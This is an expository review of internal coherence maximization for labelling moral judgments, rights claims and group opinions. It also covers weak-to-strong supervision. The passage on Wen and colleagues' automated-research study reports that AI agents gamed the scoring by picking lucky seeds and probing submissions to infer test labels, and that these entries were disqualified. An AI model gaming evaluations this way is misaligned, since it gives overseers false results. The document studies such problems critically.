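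The agreement is also among people from similar places, since the original annotators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues had ten annotators in India relabel each short commonsense example, the majority matched 93.9% of the original labels. They suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. With Mistral, ICM matched 96% of the labels in its own sample. Some of ICM's agreement with the labels may come from familiarity with the dataset or its conventions rather than a better understanding of morality.

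ETHICS includes a separate set of about 1,000 disputed stories, on which the votes were split roughly evenly. These have no golden labels, but one could check whether ICM is less confident about them than about the clear cases. Three models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of story, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.69. Alizadeh and colleagues did not report such a test for ICM.

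A model can also give the same verdict as people for a different reason. In one example from Machidon and colleagues, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the deontology items, the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant", at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

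The study compared stated reasons, which may not be what determined the models' answers. The difference still matters for training. A model that rejects excuses because they mention wrongdoing would get this example right but might reject a valid excuse that also mentions a crime. ICM's labels contain only the verdict, so they can't show which reason the model used.

### Training a model on moral labels

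Alizadeh and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train an assistant. They trained a first reward model on 4,000 Norm Bank examples that ICM had labelled, then used it to label the rest of about 199,000 examples for training a final reward model. The final model was 71% to 75% accurate on new judgments, which they report was close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels.

After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with human labels. This result is hard to interpret because Alizadeh and colleagues do not say who or what judged the responses. A judge that shared the ICM reward model's preferences would favor the assistant trained with that model. The conference version of their paper omits the experiment.

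### Statements about human rights

Alizadeh and colleagues' third test used a written standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, instead of annotators' opinions. The test comes from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), a study of a moral-judgment model called Delphi. The test combines 38 statements about rights with 213 identities, such as women, refugees, poor people and people from Norway, to produce 8,094 claims, including "poor people have the right to own property". A model makes an error if it denies a right to one of the groups.

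| Labels from | Average error rate (%) | Approximate errors among 8,094 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, zero-shot | 11.97 | 970 |
| Chat models, zero-shot | 9.85 | 800 |
| ICM | 4.1 | 330 |

A consistency rule could produce a large improvement like this by itself. The correct label for each statement is the same for every identity, so a rule requiring identical labels would reduce 8,094 decisions to 38. If a model judged each right correctly for 90% of identities, the rule could change the other 10% of labels to match the majority, which would cut the error rate from 10% to zero without the model knowing anything more about rights.

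Alizadeh and colleagues do not say which consistency rules they used. If they had strictly applied this rule to all identities, every group would have had the same error rate. But they report that religion, sexual orientation and gender identity remained difficult for ICM, which suggests that they did not apply it this way.

Mutual predictability could have a similar effect without any rule. If the labels in a prompt already give women, men and refugees the right to own property, the model can easily predict the same label for homeless people. The test rewards treating groups alike, and ICM's score rewards labels that follow a pattern, so ICM has an advantage on this test that it would not have on most moral questions. Uniform labels can still be wrong, since a model could deny a right to everyone. The improvement shows that the models usually settled on the right answer, but it is weak evidence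 that ICM removes prejudice in general.

The wording of the claims also affects the result. "Homeless people are arbitrarily arrested" can be read as a description of what happens, so a model may label it True simply because such arrests occur. The test counts this as an error. Seven of the 38 statements describe abuses like this.

Alizadeh and colleagues found far fewer errors when they asked what should be the case, and suggested that the models had learned people's aspirations against bias. A simpler explanation may be that the correct label for every claim in this version is True, because the seven abuses become statements such as "homeless people should not be arbitrarily arrested". A model that always answered True would have an error rate of 0% on this version and 18% on the original wording.

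### Predicting a group's answers

Mahbub and colleagues studied questions on which groups openly disagree. They conditioned the model on a persona (a country, a political group or a type of user) and tried to predict that persona's answers.

One survey question was whether women should have equal rights with men. For Brazil, the model judged the claim that most people from Brazil would answer "Should". This turns a question of values into a question of fact, because the claim is true if most Brazilians in the survey gave that answer, regardless of how the model itself would answer.

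The main experiment had three steps:

1. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model used ICM to label claims about one persona.
2. The chat version of the model received a description of the persona, the labelled claims and a new question.
3. For the survey questions, the researchers compared its prediction with the group's most common answer.

The researchers used four datasets. From GlobalOpinionQA, they kept 180 questions answered in 13 countries, leaving out those with more than three answer options. OpinionQA had questions from a US survey, with Democrats, Republicans and Independents as the personas. The task in Persona-Tailoring was to predict which of two responses a certain type of user would prefer, such as someone who wants short, factual answers. On OvertonBench, the model wrote answers to political questions, and another language model scored how well they represented each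 political group.

Zero-shot prompting was 63.9% accurate on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA. Prompting with ICM labels raised accuracy to 71.7% and 81.9%, within a point of the results with golden labels. On Persona-Tailoring, the two kinds of label also gave results within a point of each other.

These small differences don't show which set of labels was better. On GlobalOpinionQA, accuracy with ICM labels ranged from 66% to 79% across the four parts of the data that Mahbub and colleagues tested on. A related thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), reports somewhat lower accuracy on Persona-Tailoring, at 77.4% with ICM labels and 78.0% with golden labels.

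Many of the ICM labels were wrong. On GlobalOpinionQA, their accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. Yet golden labels, which were correct by definition, were no more useful as examples. Mahbub and colleagues concluded that the labels' coherence matters more than the accuracy of each one.

### Equally accurate but less coherent labels

To test this idea, Mahbub and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but less coherent. They randomly changed ICM's labels for each persona while keeping the total accuracy within half a percentage point. For example, if 84 of 100 ICM labels were correct, they might make ten correct labels wrong and ten wrong labels correct. That would leave 84 correct labels but move many of the mistakes.

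Mahbub and colleagues report that these labels lowered test accuracy by about eight points on both survey datasets. But their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA show a smaller drop, from 71.7% to 67.0%, and no drop on one of the four test parts. Across six models and four datasets, the altered labels still did worse than ICM's in 23 of 24 cases.

Besides reducing coherence, though, random changes to the labels could have put direct contradictions in the prompt. A question with two possible answers has one claim for each answer, and only one can be True, but the changes could mark both True or both False. If these contradictions caused most of the loss, the experiment would support ICM's logical rules but provide little evidence about its search for mutual predictability.

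The random changes could also have produced more serious mistakes than ICM's. ICM probably makes most of its mistakes on questions where a group is nearly evenly divided. Suppose 52% of Brazilians choose one answer and ICM picks the other. The label is wrong, but 48% of Brazilians agree with it. A random change is just as likely to affect a question on which 90% agree, and then the wrong label represents only 10% of people. Both mistakes reduce accuracy equally, but the second misrepresents the group much more.

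Finally, the changes could have altered the balance between True and False labels, which can strongly affect a model's predictions.

A more careful experiment would change both claims about a question together, so that exactly one remained True. It would also match the two sets by how many people agreed with each wrong label. If the less coherent set still did worse, that would be much stronger evidence that coherence itself makes examples useful.

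### Do coherent labels make groups look too uniform?

People's opinions don't always follow a predictable pattern. Most members of a party may support its position on taxes but reject its position on drugs. ICM searches for labels that predict one another, so it may replace the members' actual view on drugs with the one a stereotypical supporter would hold, which could make the labels more coherent but less accurate.

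The results for political groups give this objection some support. On OpinionQA, ICM examples significantly improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans, but not for Independents. The labels were also less accurate for Independents:

| Group | Accuracy of ICM labels on OpinionQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Democrats | 89.3 |
| Republicans | 90.1 |
| Independents | 76.5 |

Independents include people who lean towards either party and people who lean towards neither, so knowing one of their answers may not help much in predicting another. That would leave a search for mutual predictability with fewer patterns to find.

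Another possible explanation is that Independents are often close to evenly divided, so small changes in the survey sample could change their most common answer. The golden labels would then be hard to predict even from a good account of their opinions. Comparing the improvements from ICM labels and golden labels for Independents alone would help separate these explanations, but Mahbub and colleagues' breakdown by group compares ICM only with zero-shot prompting.

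ICM does not always fail on mixed groups. On OvertonBench, the average score for Independents also rose, from 3.82 to 4.18 out of 5, and ICM's labels were more accurate for them (98%) than for either party. The task was different, since ICM had to decide which written answers represented each group, and a cautious or balanced answer may fit Independents well. Some countries gained little or nothing from ICM examples, perhaps because the model knew less about them.

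A direct test of the objection would compare the spread of opinions a model predicts with the spread in the survey. Mahbub and colleagues write that they made this comparison, but the figure they cite shows only accuracy for each persona, so their results do not establish whether ICM makes groups look more uniform than they are.

Labels of this kind inevitably lose some variety of opinion, even when every label is correct. A country split 51 to 49 gets the same label as one split 99 to 1, while countries at 51% and 49% get opposite labels. Golden labels have the same limitation, so matching them can't show that a method represents a group's disagreements.

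The model's confidence doesn't measure the size of a majority. A 90% probability that most Brazilians would answer "Should" doesn't mean that 90% of Brazilians would, because the model could be almost certain of a narrow majority. Estimating the size would require a different claim, such as one about how a randomly chosen person would answer or what percentage of people agree.

Another approach is to train models to predict each annotator's judgment separately and then combine the predictions, as Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) did in *Dealing with Disagreements*. On seven tasks, this worked at least as well as training on majority labels, and the models' uncertainty better predicted where people disagreed. Their method requires labels from each annotator, which ICM is meant to avoid. Mahbub and colleagues suggest extending their personas to individual users but have not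 tested this.

Predicting each person's judgments separately may also be least accurate for the people whose views a majority label leaves out. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested several algorithms that predict individual annotators and found larger errors for those who disagreed more with the others. Having less training data about a person mattered much less than expected.

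## What happens when the model represents the concept poorly, and how much can outside labels repair?

A base model can learn a group's opinions from text its members wrote, but one person's private taste may not appear in any text. Wen and colleagues built a task around such a taste to show where internal coherence maximization (ICM) must fail.

### A private taste for poems about the sun

The researchers imagined a person who preferred whichever poem in a pair mentioned the sun, but they asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model only which poem was better. ICM's labels were no more accurate than guesses.

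The model lacked a fact about the person that was in neither the poems nor the instruction, so a longer search or a larger model would not have supplied it.

ICM's score can't identify the person's taste either. If every label but one follows that taste, the model could probably work out the rule from the other pairs and predict the missing label, so the correct labelling may have high mutual predictability. But so may a labelling that always prefers the longer poem, or the one that rhymes. The word "better" favours whichever labelling fits the ordinary idea of a good poem. If that idea has nothing to do with the sun, about half its labels will be correct.

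A few answers from the person would help a lot. Suppose the model can recognize 1,000 features that might explain the preference, and each wrong one matches the person's choice in half of the pairs. After ten labelled pairs, only about one wrong feature would still fit all the answers. The model would need more pairs in practice because real features overlap. For example, poems about the sun may also tend to be cheerful. The person could also just tell the model that they like poems about the sun.

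### Weak representation in smaller models

Even when the instruction names the right concept, the model may apply it unreliably. On TruthfulQA, ICM's labels were moderately less useful than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but about equally useful with the 70-billion-parameter one. The instruction was the same, so the difference presumably comes from the models. Since the small model did better with golden labels than with its own, it had some ability that ICM failed to bring out.

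A larger model doesn't always help ICM's labels match outside labels. In the reward-model experiments, human labels outperformed ICM's only with the stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues explain that ICM is limited by what a model can already do, whereas good outside labels can add to the model's abilities.

OLMo-3-7B, the smallest model Mahbub and colleagues tested, did worse on three of the four persona datasets with ICM's labels than with no examples. They conclude that the method requires a model with a minimum level of ability. On OpinionQA, the survey of US political groups, this model was close to chance even with golden labels in the prompt, so better labels would not have solved the problem there.

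On the other datasets, the cause is harder to identify. The OLMo base model produced the labels and its instruction-trained version used them, so either step could have failed. Giving the small model the labels that Llama 70B produced would show which step failed.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how well ICM will work. On Persona-Tailoring, where the task is to predict which response a type of user prefers, the smaller model in each family gained more from ICM than the larger one. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the task was easy enough for small models. Size is also unclear for Qwen-3, because the 30-billion-parameter version uses only about three billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 14-billion-parameter version does.

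### How many labels does each problem need?

A model that has a concept but isn't using it can score the same as one that never learned it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell these cases apart by measuring how much a model absorbs from its training labels.

They train the model on one label at a time and record how many bits each label costs just before the model learns from it. A label to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a more predictable label costs less. The excess description length is

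EDL = (total cost of the *n* training labels) − *n* × (average cost of a new label after training)

Subtracting the loss that remains after training leaves a measure of how much the model learned that also helps on new examples.

In an invented example, one model already represents the concept and only has to identify it as the relevant one. Its first five labels take one bit each to encode, and every later label takes 0.1 bits. Another model has to learn the concept, and the number of bits it needs per label falls steadily from 1 to 0.6 after 100 labels and 0.2 after 200.

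| | EDL after 100 labels (bits) | EDL after 200 labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept already learned | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Concept learned from the labels | 20 | 80 |

Five labels are enough for the first model, while the second is still learning after 100. Results for the taste for poems about the sun should resemble the first row. A weakly represented concept would probably fall between the two.

Accuracy gains slowed similarly in the earlier results on mathematics solutions. The first 2,500 or so golden labels raised accuracy by 30 points, while the much larger training set that Shrivastava and colleagues used added only about ten more.

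Calculating the EDL requires trusted labels, both to train the model and to measure how well it predicts new ones. A person could label a hundred examples according to their own taste, but nobody can supply trusted labels for a task that people can't judge. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model may improve early in training just because it is learning the answer format, and this improvement could be mistaken for a sign that it already had the concept.

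### Which countries does the model represent poorly?

Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to predict survey answers and found large differences between countries. ICM's labels helped substantially for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria or Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of which countries gain most from ICM. The main text says that ICM helps least with populations that rarely appear in the model's training text, but an appendix says that the gains were largest where the model had been least accurate without examples. Both could be true if low initial accuracy had little to do with a lack of training text, but the paper doesn't measure how much of that text is about each country.

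Britain doesn't fit the first account. It had one of the three lowest accuracies after ICM, along with Nigeria and Indonesia, yet English-language training data surely contains a lot of British text. Label quality doesn't explain the low accuracy either. The labels were 83.5% accurate for Britain and 82.4% for Indonesia, both above the 13-country average of 80.8%. Pakistan had the least accurate labels, at 72.5%, but was not among the three.

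### Asking a person about the least predictable answers

For these three countries, Mahbub and colleagues added a small amount of human feedback:

1. Run ICM on the claims about one country.
2. Find the question whose label is hardest to predict from the others.
3. Ask a person for the correct answer.
4. Fix that answer and run ICM again, so that the search can change the other labels but not this one.

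They split the data into four parts and did this once for each part, so each country needed four answers. For comparison, they tried random questions and active learning, which here meant asking about the questions where the model was least confident when given labelled examples in its prompt.

| Country | Least predictable label (%) | Active learning (%) | Random question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
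| Britain | 76 | 72 | 61 |
| Indonesia | 61 | 54 | 54 |
| Nigeria | 70 | 37 | 42 |

These figures are accuracy on questions not used in the search. The result for Nigeria is striking because each search had only one fixed answer. That answer must have changed many other labels, which were 92% accurate with this method, compared with 77% in the main experiment.

One possible explanation is that the model can form two coherent pictures of Nigerian opinion, one more accurate than the other. A label would favour the more accurate one only if it answered a question on which the two differ. A label that is hard to predict from the others may be more likely to answer such a question. Mahbub and colleagues did not test this explanation.

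The feedback did not always improve the labels. For Indonesia, the labels were 75% accurate after the model asked about the least predictable one, compared with 81% after a random question and 82% in the main experiment. But the less accurate labels led to better predictions on the test questions.

### How reliable is the result for Nigeria?

Mahbub and colleagues don't report how many test questions each country had. The whole dataset has 180 questions, but the published label accuracies suggest that ICM labelled only about 100 claims per country. Germany's 88.68%, for example, fits 94 correct labels out of 106. With 100 test questions, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about seven points. Nigeria's lead of 28 points over random questions is much larger, but Indonesia's lead of seven points could easily be chance, and so could Britain's lead of four points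 over active learning.

The standard error doesn't include variation in the search. Every search used the same random seed, and ICM can settle on different labels from different starting points. If one run for Nigeria happened to go well and another badly, the gap could be large even if the choice of question hardly mattered. Repeating the experiment with ten or twenty seeds would test this.

It is also unclear how much accuracy improved for Nigeria. A figure caption gives the gain as 33%, and the text describes a rise of more than thirty points from a "roughly even baseline". If accuracy rose by 33 points to reach 70%, it started at 37%, which is not roughly even. If it rose by a third, it started at about 53% and gained 17 points. In that case, answers to random questions would have made the predictions worse than no feedback.

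The paper also says in one place that these countries were chosen because they had the lowest accuracy, and in another because their differences were statistically significant. Either criterion could exaggerate the benefit of the feedback. Some countries with low accuracy may have had an unlucky first search, and these would tend to improve on a second attempt anyway. Choosing countries with significant differences leaves out those where the feedback did little.

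The "person" in these experiments was survey data giving the country's most common answer. A real Nigerian would know their own opinion but might be wrong about the majority's. The related thesis *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* claims more modestly that human correction "may support bounded post hoc revision". It tested this on a separate part of OpinionQA.

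### Using a weaker model's labels as an anchor

Outside labels can also come from another model. In their 2026 study of automated research, Wen and colleagues used a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters as a teacher for a Qwen base model with four billion. The smaller model stands in for people who have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents searched for ways to get the best performance from the larger model. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

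The measure of success was again performance gap recovered (PGR), where 0 means no better than the weak teacher and 1 means as good as training on correct labels.

One of the agents' methods, mentioned earlier, combines the teacher's labels with a probe from contrast-consistent search (CCS) and has a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences. Each contrast pair consists of the same two responses in both orders.

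The method uses the teacher's labels to decide which of the probe's two groups means "the first response is better", choosing the reading that agrees with the labels more often. Even a teacher that is a poor judge of individual responses can settle this. Suppose the probe is 80% accurate when read correctly, the teacher is 60% accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree on 56% of the comparisons if the probe is read correctly and 44% if it is reversed. The majority would almost always give the right reading with 1,000 comparisons, and nearly 90% of the time with 100.

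The teacher can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the probe, however.

The method then gives each comparison a weight that sets how often it is used in training. If the probe and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidence scores. If they disagree, it is the lower score multiplied by a small number. For example, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and a multiplier of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.06 if they disagree. The strong model trains on the teacher's labels, so the probe mainly determines which of those labels to trust.

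After one pass of this training, the method makes small random changes to the model and favours those that raise another score, which needs no labels. Let *p* be the model's probability that response A is better when A comes first, and *q* its probability that B is better when B comes first. The score for the pair is

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|

The first part is high when the model's preference survives the change of order, and the second when the model is confident.

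| Behaviour | *p* | *q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in both orders | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Prefers B in both orders | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Prefers whichever response comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Like the CCS loss, this score rewards consistency and confidence but is the same for a correct preference and its reverse. The earlier training on the teacher's labels therefore has to make the model favor the correct one. The method repeats the procedure with 16 random seeds and combines the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

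Wen and colleagues don't report how much each part contributed, so the PGR of 0.93 can't be credited to CCS alone. That figure may also be too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to choose lucky random seeds, and some worked out the correct labels for individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

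Tests on other tasks are more informative, because the agents developed their methods on chat preferences. The method that did best on chat preferences, with a PGR of 0.97, recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions without examples, which were much less accurate for code, and the teacher's labels evidently did not make up for this.

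### A production trial with faint preferences

Wen and colleagues also tried one method, not the CCS one, on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data showing which chat responses people found more helpful. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the method identified in the technical post had a PGR of only 0.78.

This method treats the outside labels as evidence that may be wrong. The base model first chooses between responses A and B under several prompt templates and in both orders. The method then estimates how reliable each outside label is and combines the label with the base model's preference. The model trains on the combined labels, and its new predictions help revise those labels in two further rounds.

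Suppose outside labels are right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a label favouring A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

| Base model's probability for A (%) | Combined probability for A (%) | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37 | B |
| 45 | 66 | A |
| 50 | 70 | A |

The base model can overturn this label only if it gives A a probability below 30%. If it favors B only slightly, the label stays the same, even when B is the right answer.

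This is roughly what happened in production. The best version of the method improved results by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues found that the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked the model in the wrong way, because they only tried having it choose between A and B in a single word, without reasoning first.

There is some evidence for this explanation. When ICM used the base version of the same model to label 5,000 pairs of responses, a reward model trained on those labels was 79% accurate on RewardBench. The model can evidently compare responses fairly well in some settings. But the production pairs may have been harder to tell apart than those in RewardBench, in which case a better question might not help much.

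### Telling a missing concept from a weak one

A user without golden labels can still look for signs of whether the concept is missing from the task, as with the poems, or weak in the model. The two cases should respond differently to some simple changes, though nobody has tested this systematically.

| Change | If the concept is missing from the task | If the concept is weak in the model |
|---|---|---|
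| Describe the concept in one more sentence | Many labels change, and the new ones are confident | Labels remain uncertain |
| Ask the same question in another way | Labels follow the same wrong concept | Labels often change |
| Use a more capable model | Labels still follow the wrong concept | Labels become more confident |
| Add a dozen answers from the person concerned | The model can soon predict that person's other answers | Predictions improve slowly, if at all |

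Asking the model to explain its labels may also help. A reader who commented on the blog post by Wen and colleagues did this after every 100 calls to the model. With the poems, an explanation that mentioned rhythm and imagery but not the sun would show the user what was missing. The explanation might not match how the model chose the labels, so the user could check it by giving it to a fresh copy of the model and seeing whether that copy produces the same labels.

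Consistent answers don't show that a model represents a group well. On the survey questions about countries, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model usually marked exactly one of two opposite answers True, even without examples, but it was only 54% accurate.

High confidence isn't enough either. The model's confidence on these questions differed from its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average when ICM's labels were in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues found that methods were often overconfident about value questions with no correct answer. Low confidence is more informative because it suggests that the model represents the concept poorly or that the question is badly put.

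The coherence score is also hard to interpret. For each of the three countries with feedback, the question-selection method that produced the most coherent labels also produced the most accurate predictions. But Indonesia's labels were more coherent than Britain's (150 versus 125), while its predictions were much less accurate. Coherence also fell after the feedback, while accuracy rose. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, and scores for different groups aren't comparable.

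Another possible sign is how many training steps a model takes to collapse. He and colleagues use this measure to compare models, and it ranged from 14 to 195 steps across seven models. They say the measure needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as reward accuracy below 1%, which may be hard to measure on a task without an answer key.
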